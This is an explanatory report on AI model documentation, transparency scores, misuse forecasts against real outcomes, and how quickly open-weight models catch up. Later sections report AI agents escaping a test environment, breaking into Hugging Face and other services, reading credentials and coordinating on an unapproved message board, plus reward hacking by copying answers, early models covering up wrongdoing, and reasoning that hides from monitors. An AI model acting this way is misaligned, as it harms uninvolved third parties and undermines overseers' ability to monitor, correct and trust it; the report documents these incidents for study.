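Developers now give less detail about their training data. OpenAI never released the GPT-2 dataset, but it explained how it chose pages: it took those linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes) and left out Wikipedia. Several researchers built similar datasets from that description. Anthropic describes its data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It explains how its web crawler behaves but doesn't disclose what the crawler collected.

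Companies have stronger reasons to be vague about their training data than they had in 2019. Competitors could copy a good selection of data, and authors and publishers could sue over it. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025.

OpenAI did not really provide results by group for GPT-2 either. Its model card said only that the two largest versions did not differ significantly on tests of gender, racial and religious bias, not how biased either one was. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a standard set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A text might mention an older and a younger job applicant, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the computer. When the text did not contain the answer, Mythos Preview correctly declined to choose every time. When the text did contain it, the model answered 84.6% of questions correctly, down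 from 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's overall bias scores were close to zero, which can mean either that a model shows little bias or that its biases cancel out, as when it favours older people on some questions and younger people on others. Mitchell and colleagues asked for separate results to catch this kind of cancellation.

Anthropic also reported much that was unflattering. It described early versions of Mythos Preview taking reckless actions and covering up wrongdoing, and admitted to problems in its own safety procedures. It judged that the model had not sped up AI research enough to cross a threshold in its safety framework, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The 2018 format had no place for such findings, because models such as smile detectors do not take actions. This was also the first time Anthropic had published such information about a model that the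 public could not use.

A reader might still struggle to use so much material. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises system cards for concentrating on the model, despite their name, and leaving out the parts of the system around it, such as access controls and logging. Few companies update a card with failures that occur after release. The material is also spread over several documents. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to a separate, redacted risk report. Anthropic also still keeps a short card for each model on its website, with its release date, acceptable uses and a description of its training data.

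### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Many of its authors worked on the Stanford proposals of 2021 and 2022. The questions cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and its use and effects. This is far more than a model card covers, so the index tests openness in general.

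| Edition | Companies | How the team got its information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched for public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Asked companies to submit reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Used reports from seven companies and searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta first in 2023 and Amazon last, with a score of 12 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions, but much of the rise in scores came from a change of method. Companies could now answer a question by disclosing something new in their report, and on average each did so for about 17 questions. This was still progress, because the reports were public. It also shows that companies had kept some information private simply because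 nobody had asked for it.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the questions, and Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that several became harder to satisfy. The index also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score, 14. A company could therefore disclose the same information as in 2024 and score lower, and the average could fall even if no company changed what it disclosed.

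Scores also fell at companies that had been in the index before, so new companies don't explain the whole decline. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025, so their scores may have fallen because the team had to search for the information itself. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so either the questions got harder or the companies disclosed less. Wan and colleagues found some clear cases of companies disclosing less. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

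The safest conclusion is that average openness in 2025 was low and had not clearly improved since 2023. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business. IBM and the two next-highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments ask questions, which fits the incentive Mitchell and colleagues had counted on. Companies that sell to consumers generally scored lower. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, also scored lower, averaging 30; publishing a model's weights does not require a company to explain how it produced them.

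A good score doesn't show that a developer's tests were good, because a developer can fully document a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of good testing.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three of the leading American developers released major models or products before the safety documentation was ready, or without any.

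| Model or product | Released | Card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available, though anybody could already use it. When the card arrived, it was only a few pages long and contained little about dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Exempting less capable models is defensible, but OpenAI decided for itself which models were exempt.

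A three-week delay matters, even though a card stays online for years, because companies choose a model and build it into their products in the days after its release. A warning that comes later is harder to act on. Grok 4's card came out six weeks after the model, when millions of people had already been able to use it.

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. The system card came out with the announcement on 7 April, which was on time by the usual standard. But by then the company had been using the model internally for six weeks, and Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine this stage of internal use.

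### Documentation becomes law

The European Union's AI Act has required documentation for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A developer must keep technical records for the AI Office, the EU's regulator, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them and report serious incidents.

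A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to comply with the Act. It includes a standard form for documenting a model, in some ways the nearest thing to an official model card. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should also send the AI Office a safety report before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign have to show another way that they comply.

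Most of this information goes to the regulator or to business customers, not to the public. The summary of training data is the main exception. The EU's template asks large companies to list the top 10% of websites they collected data from, by amount of text. That would bring back something like the list OpenAI published voluntarily for GPT-2. But models released before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

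SB 53, the California law that also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, took the opposite approach and made publication mandatory. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on it by the day of release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Had it been in force, the law would have prohibited xAI from releasing Grok 4 six weeks before publishing its model card, if the model was above the threshold. The law doesn't require developers to report results by group. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a general description of training data, and xAI sued to overturn it.

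These laws don't cover most models on Hugging Face, which are far too small to reach either threshold. Standards might cover some of them, but following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. A draft standard from September 2025 contains one template for datasets and another for models, much as researchers suggested in 2018. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses this draft as its reference.

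Little enforcement has happened so far. The European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on training, though the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit could be greater.

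### Can a document restrain anyone?

Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can inform people but can't limit what they do or decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a developer warns against using its model for medical advice, a clinic can still download the model and ignore the warning. They want cards to work with a usage policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. Only 106 of the 500 models they examined had a usage policy. Alibaba has written one for its Qwen models, but doesn't mention it on their cards and releases most of the models under a licence that permits any use.

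The last example also suggests a partial reply. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no reasonable chance to see, and someone downloading a model would look at the card. Displaying the policy prominently there gives the developer a better chance of enforcing it later, even though the card does not directly restrain anybody.

The more important reply is that other people can use what a card reveals. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that policymakers would use the cards, and that people harmed by a model would use them as evidence when seeking a remedy. SB 53 strengthens these uses by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A company can therefore get into legal trouble for making such a statement in a system card, which could hardly have happened with the GPT-2 card.

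In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required precautions that the company had not taken. OpenAI said that the framework did not require them in this case. The group had no inside information and based its complaint on comparing the published framework with what OpenAI had published about the model.

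## Which predictions about capabilities and misuse came true?

All four misuses that OpenAI listed in February 2019 have happened, but they took years longer than the company expected, needed much better models than GPT-2, and have mostly done less damage than it feared. Forecasters from 2019 to 2021 were weaker on unintended harms. They also assumed that a model was harmless until its developer released it, which was true of GPT-2 but is not true of the best models of 2026.

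### What the forecasters expected

OpenAI warned that language models like GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and produce abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages. It didn't say when these misuses might occur, and it allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". At the time, getting a good result from GPT-2 took a few attempts. The model wrote something reasonable about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, but often did badly on technical ones.

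By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had sorted potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was curious or ideological people with few skills, the middle tier was people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and the top tier was well-funded, patient groups, such as those working for states. OpenAI expected its staged release to affect mainly the lower two tiers. The report also named four trends to watch: models would move onto people's own devices, users would get more control over the text, tools would become easier to use, and researchers would do more work on risk.

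CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) had more evidence behind it, because OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3 and they tested it on six propaganda tasks. GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change. It needed more human help to write messages for a particular religious or ethnic group, though a person working with it could do this in minutes. In a survey, the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans.

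CSET called its results a low-end estimate because a government would have more money and fewer scruples. But it claimed only the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated propaganda, and it expected GPT-3 to help propagandists rather than replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) noted that CSET found no system that could do the whole job of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a propaganda campaign around the 2016 US election.

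Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to make harmful content better, cheaper and more personalized. One Russian operation against Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later one paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. The researchers expected that with a foundation model, a few editors could correct the output, and a government would no longer have to hire native speakers who might expose the operation. They also warned about harassment, citing Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who withdrew from public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic video.

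### The forecasts against the record

The dates in the fourth column are approximate, because people usually misuse a tool for some time before anyone documents it.

| Forecast | Made by | When expected | First documented at scale | Severity by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | OpenAI, 2019 | Soon, no date | 2023 | Common and cheap, with little measured effect on elections |
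| Impersonation | OpenAI, 2019 | Soon, no date | 2024 | Very large losses for some victims, often through fake voices and video |
| Abusive or faked posts | OpenAI, 2019 | Soon, no date | 2024 | Many campaigns, few with a large audience |
| Spam and phishing | OpenAI, 2019 | Soon, no date | 2025 | More convincing scams, but nobody knows AI's share of the losses |
| Easier tools bring in unskilled abusers | Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | Gradually | 2022 to 2023 | High, above all for sexual images |
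| Models run on personal devices | Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | Gradually | 2023 | Harmless in itself, but no developer can monitor the use |
| AI helps propagandists without replacing them | CSET, 2021 | Already possible | 2023 | Moderate |
| Cheap, personal harassment | Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | No date | 2023 | Severe for the victims |
| Models become strong detectors of synthetic content | Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | No date | Not yet for ordinary text | |

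The last forecast, that there would be a good detector for synthetic text, was the least successful. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detection tool that caught only 26% of synthetic text, and withdrew it six months later. CSET had advised defenders to focus less on who wrote a text and to target the fake accounts that spread it. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected platforms to rely on data such as how fast an account posts. Both ideas have aged better than the forecast about detectors.

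### Propaganda

In early 2024, OpenAI started publishing reports on the abusers it bans. That May it described five propaganda campaigns and rated none above 2 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign's claims spread beyond its own accounts. Later campaigns were more ambitious, though not necessarily more effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign whose accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. It seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

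The most serious case so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian one invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

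Generated text played a surprisingly small part in a Russian influence operation that otherwise sounds like the future OpenAI feared in 2019. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the operation recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was these recruits' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but mostly they used it to write reports to their superiors.

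Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another case in which a model was used for paperwork. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but it edited the same user's status reports on a much wider effort to suppress dissent. None of the early forecasts predicted that propagandists would use models for administrative work. This use helped OpenAI learn about the effort, because the model ran on its servers and it could read the reports. Some of the successes they describe may be exaggerated, since people often overstate their results when writing to superiors.

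Independent research supports CSET's forecast fairly well. Researchers at Clemson University studied a pro-Russian website that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as before. In a survey published in 2024 of more than 8,000 Americans, about 24% of those who had read nothing agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who had read real foreign propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's text was therefore about as persuasive as human propaganda, at least within a few minutes of reading.

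However, human-written propaganda was never scarce, and a government that already has more articles than readers gains little from generating more. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. This is the company's own figure and covers only what the fact-checkers reviewed, but it suggests that AI content was a small share of election misinformation.

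Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, thought that state-backed groups, the top tier of abusers, would be the hardest to observe. Since then OpenAI has repeatedly found people who seem to work for states using ordinary ChatGPT accounts, in the Russian case through software that hid their location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two groups of accounts that probably came from China. But a company can catch only its own customers, and a more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer would see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used more than one company's model, so OpenAI sees only part of what even the people it catches are doing.

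### Fraud

Criminals have got more out of language models than propagandists have, probably because a scammer needs only one person to believe the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers replied to the men's posts about golf, using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a foreigner. This was a "pig butchering" scam, in which the criminal wins someone's trust over weeks before proposing a fake investment. The case closely matches what Bommasani and colleagues predicted about language and personalisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a scam from Cambodia that offered people fake paid tasks, comment spam from the Philippines, and applicants who used deception to get jobs.

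The phishing forecast has experimental support too. In a 2024 study led by Fred Heiding at Harvard, 101 people received emails urging them to click a link. The click rate was about 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails that human experts had personalized, and 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written without help. OpenAI was right about this danger, but GPT-2 could not have done the same work, because the system had to look people up online and write coherent messages about what it found.

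Impersonators mostly used fake audio and video. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got phone calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. The same month, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was fake. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that fake text, images and audio might combine in new ways, which fairly describes how such frauds work.

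It is much harder to say how much money AI has helped criminals steal. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, four times as much as in 2020. About half of the increase came from investment scams, which were already growing very quickly before ChatGPT existed. The totals don't separate scams that used AI from the rest, and victims usually can't tell who or what wrote the messages.

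For several years, the companies saw few new kinds of misuse. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups were using its Gemini models to work faster, not to do things they couldn't do before. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) says OpenAI found something similar that October, with criminals and state groups adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Anthropic's reports from the same year were already less reassuring, mainly because of the hacking they described.

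### Clark's verdict, and the importance of a text box

In 2024 Clark revisited the list he had helped write. He concluded that everything on it had come true, though mostly much later and with far more capable models than GPT-2. The developments OpenAI had thought imminent were further off and, so far, less significant than it expected. He admitted that OpenAI had done no experiment to support its warning about impersonation, though it had studied how readers responded to synthetic news.

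Two and a half years later, Clark's point about timing still holds. His point about severity holds for propaganda but is more doubtful for fraud. He also considered only the harms on the list, which omitted some of the worst ones.

Clark blamed the bad timing partly on OpenAI's staff having asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, have as much skill and money as OpenAI. Most people who want to cheat or harass somebody are not engineers, and to use GPT-2 in 2019 they would have had to download code, get it running and discard many bad results. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, they could just type a request.

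The same thing happened with images. According to Clark, abuse rose after simple websites appeared that produced a realistic face at the press of a button, and again after people built easy-to-use programs around Stable Diffusion. To their credit, Solaiman and colleagues listed easier tools as a trend and compared a future text generator to a program that lets unskilled people join an attack on a website, but they didn't base the staged release on ease of use. OpenAI held back versions of GPT-2 according to size, although a small model in a simple app can attract far more abusers than a large one that only a programmer can run.

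An easy-to-use app is harder to police when someone builds it on an open-weight model, because its operator may have no interest in closing a scammer's account.

### What the lists left out

Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been to produce poor content for money, which isn't malicious and wasn't on OpenAI's list. In May 2023 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, counted 49 sites that consisted largely of AI-written articles with little human oversight. Two years later it counted 1,271. Many exist to collect advertising revenue. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories because it had received about 500 machine-written ones in less than three weeks. The senders were mostly hoping for a fee. Each sender did almost no harm individually, but editors had to read the submissions.

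OpenAI's list also left out sexual imagery, understandably, because GPT-2 produced only text. But there was already plenty of evidence of the problem. In September 2019 the company Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 fake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Bommasani and colleagues included the problem in their report two years later, but the debate about releasing models was mostly about elections and fake news, and the people most likely to suffer from image generators had little part in it.

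To compare risks more carefully, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that open-weight models added considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images and that good defences were hard to find. A user can run an image generator at home, remove its filter and train it on photographs of one person.

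Hosted access did not guarantee that developers would prevent misuse either. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked xAI's hosted chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. xAI controlled the model and could have blocked such requests from the start, but it tightened the rules only after governments began to threaten and investigate it.

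Harm to chatbot users is even further from the 2019 list, because the user is the victim and nobody has to intend the harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or roughly 1.2 million of its about 800 million users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of these people worse, and it may have helped some of them.

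A DeepMind report from December 2021 correctly warned that people might trust or rely on a chatbot too much if it seemed human. The proposals for governing release offered little protection against this, because vetting customers keeps out people with bad intentions but doesn't protect a lonely teenager who comes to rely on a chatbot.

Hacking is the most important omission from OpenAI's list of possible misuses of GPT-2. Brundage, Clark and others had warned in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that it might automate cyberattacks. Leaving this out was still reasonable, because GPT-2 made basic errors such as describing fires burning under water. As late as 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk for finding software flaws. They said this might change, and it did. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal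 data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state group had used the same product against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. By autumn 2026 such attacks had become common enough for the British and American governments to warn about them.

In all of those attacks, a person chose the victim. Bommasani and colleagues had defined misuse as people deliberately using a model's abilities to cause harm. That definition fits both cases Anthropic described, but not what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

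### Is a model harmless until its release?

Nearly all of the early proposals took effect when a developer was about to give outsiders access to a model. Staged release delayed that access, publication norms were meant to make researchers think before granting it, and structured access controlled how outsiders could use the model afterward. A developer could withhold a model that seemed too dangerous, and doing so was supposed to prevent the harm.

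This was a good assumption for GPT-2, which did nothing except produce text when prompted. An unreleased copy could harm people only if it leaked or OpenAI misused it. Solaiman and colleagues considered leaks, but they had no reason to worry that GPT-2 would do anything to OpenAI's computers.

The leading models of 2026 work as agents that write and run programs, often for hours. Developers have to give them computers and difficult tasks to train and test them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, running their own programs on its servers and downloading private code. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated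 over several days on a message board that OpenAI had never approved.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that two models took part in the breakout and that the one mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI used only internally. Withholding that model from the public therefore did not protect Hugging Face or the customers of two other services whose accounts the agents got into, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, the kind of access that someone trying to steal a model would want.

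OpenAI could have stopped the incident earlier. About two months before it became public, one of the company's teams had noticed an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI accepted in its report that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, since agents had sometimes been rewarded after getting around an obstacle in a way they weren't supposed to. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and got credit.

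Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Three of the leading developers had made versions of the same mistake, probably because they had all built their strongest protections around the products that customers use.

By November the worry had spread to models that the companies might never release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Training by reward makes models better at cheating, and the newest ones show less of their reasoning or give a misleading version of it, which makes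 them harder to monitor. Some of these people think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Unnamed sources can't show how common such views are among thousands of employees, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Still, some of the companies' leaders have said similar things under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote publicly in September that development was getting too fast to keep safe.

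One option under discussion is for companies to keep their best models for internal use and sell outsiders only limited products based on them. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-2 in February 2019. This approach would still prevent some harm, because criminals can't use a model they can't access. It would not stop a model from attacking other people's computers during a test, and it could make that danger worse if companies increasingly used their most capable models for their own research while fewer outsiders could examine them. The companies would also have an advantage that nobody else could check.

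An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the old assumption, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." California has partly taken the same view since January 2026, when it began requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic also said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

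## How fast did capabilities spread, and through whom?

The public waited about six months for a rough copy of GPT-2, about two years for a model comparable to GPT-3, and 16 months for one that matched GPT-4. In 2026, most estimates of the delay fall between two and seven months. The early proposals addressed a few American laboratories and universities, but Chinese companies now publish most of the best open-weight models. Meta, which used to lead in open-weight releases, has started keeping its best model closed.

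### What lag measures

Lag is the time between when a closed model first reaches a level of ability and when an open-weight model first does. To measure it, researchers choose a test, decide what counts as reaching a score, and pick a date for each model. They normally count from a closed model's public release, because they rarely know when its developer first had it working.

The estimated lag can vary widely with the capability level chosen for comparison. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. TIME, citing Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI trends, reported that year that the model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same model only 71 days behind.

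Both figures can be right. Meta's release came 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was somewhat better than GPT-4. Because the best closed models had improved slowly since GPT-4, Meta had nearly caught up with GPT-4o once it caught up with GPT-4. The 16-month figure measures how long GPT-4's abilities stayed behind an API, and the 71-day figure measures how up to date the best open-weight model was at release.

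The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December Raschka put the gap at 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

### Three ways for an ability to spread

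A developer can read what another has published and train a similar model from scratch. Ben Cottier studied how this happened with GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Few developers tried to copy GPT-3 exactly. Most made small changes to published methods and produced comparable models. Cottier found nine such models from before May 2022, none of which had widely accessible weights.

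Capabilities spread much faster when a model's weights are released or leaked, because the recipients don't have to train anything. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B, Meta's equivalent of GPT-3. By that estimate, this one release gave more people access to such a model than two years of training by other companies had. The LLaMA leak of 2023 also gave many people access to a model, but without Meta's consent.

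Capabilities also spread through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA had, and the project cost less than $600. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a much larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

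Some companies have tried to make their closed models harder to imitate. OpenAI published little about GPT-4, then hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It gave competition as one of its reasons for hiding the reasoning. DeepSeek still published a comparable model, R1, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

### Why GPT-3 took so long to copy

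The table compares well-known closed models with the first models of similar ability whose weights were available to outsiders. The rows rely on different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Closed model | Released or announced | Comparable model | Weights available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B | May 2022, to approved researchers | 23 months |
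| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2 months |

The lag given for GPT-3 is on the short side, because it counts OPT-175B, which the general public could not download. Anyone could download BLOOM from July 2022, but that November Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that standard, the lag may have been more than two and a half years.

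Money explains most of the increase after GPT-2, which a student with a sponsor could afford to train. Cottier estimates that computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to about $49 million, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. Expertise was the next obstacle. Data and ideas were minor obstacles because data cost far less than computing and OpenAI had published most of the ideas.

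EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, tried to replicate GPT-3 with sponsored computing and reached 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier estimates that publishing OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta only two weeks. Both savings are small compared with a lag of 23 months, which suggests that withholding code was a weak precaution against companies with good engineers.

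GPT-3's abilities reached other large companies much sooner than they reached the public. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the money and the engineers, but according to Cottier, they hadn't appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger ones improved. Publicity about GPT-3 changed that, and Cottier ranks it as the most important factor in speeding up the spread. Cottier guesses that without the relevant papers, nobody else would have made the discovery for another six months, with a wide range of one to 18 months.

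Delaying publication also worked to some extent. OpenAI seems to have published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and DeepMind waited about nine months to publish Gopher. Both delays were partly meant to slow access to a powerful model, and Cottier thinks they probably did, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Why the lag got shorter

By 2022 a company could build a model similar to GPT-3 for much less money. Cottier puts the cost of the final training run of OPT-175B at $1.7 million, about a seventh of what GPT-3's cost. Part of the saving came from newer chips and part from published research and free software. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, reports that developing it produced a seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions. Meta also released its logbook of the problems its engineers had run into, which helped the next group avoid them.

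Some companies then caught up by spending heavily. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly twice as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 beat both models on Epoch AI's general index of ability, after training with about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4. A developer could evidently catch up either by spending as much as Meta or by using better methods, and DeepSeek published its methods along with its weights.

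In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread of capabilities to imitation. They divide the history of language models into an era when developers simply made models bigger, an era of reasoning models, and an era of agents. A leading company starts each era by jumping ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and close the gap, sometimes using distillation. They calculate that the time open models need to catch up with the first closed model has fallen by about half from each era to the next.

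This account fits o1 and R1 well, but its trend rests on only two halvings across three eras. Cloutier and colleagues also used different tests for each era and admit that picking the leading models involves judgment. Their idea of a cycle is more convincing than the exact rate. The cycle also explains why estimates made a few months apart can disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking, since a new closed model immediately widens the gap.

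### Four months or seven?

In May 2026, Epoch AI published one of the most careful estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It estimated that from January to May, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and eight points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months and about seven points.

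The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch AI describes eight points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's definition of catching up. The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed model that is probably better.

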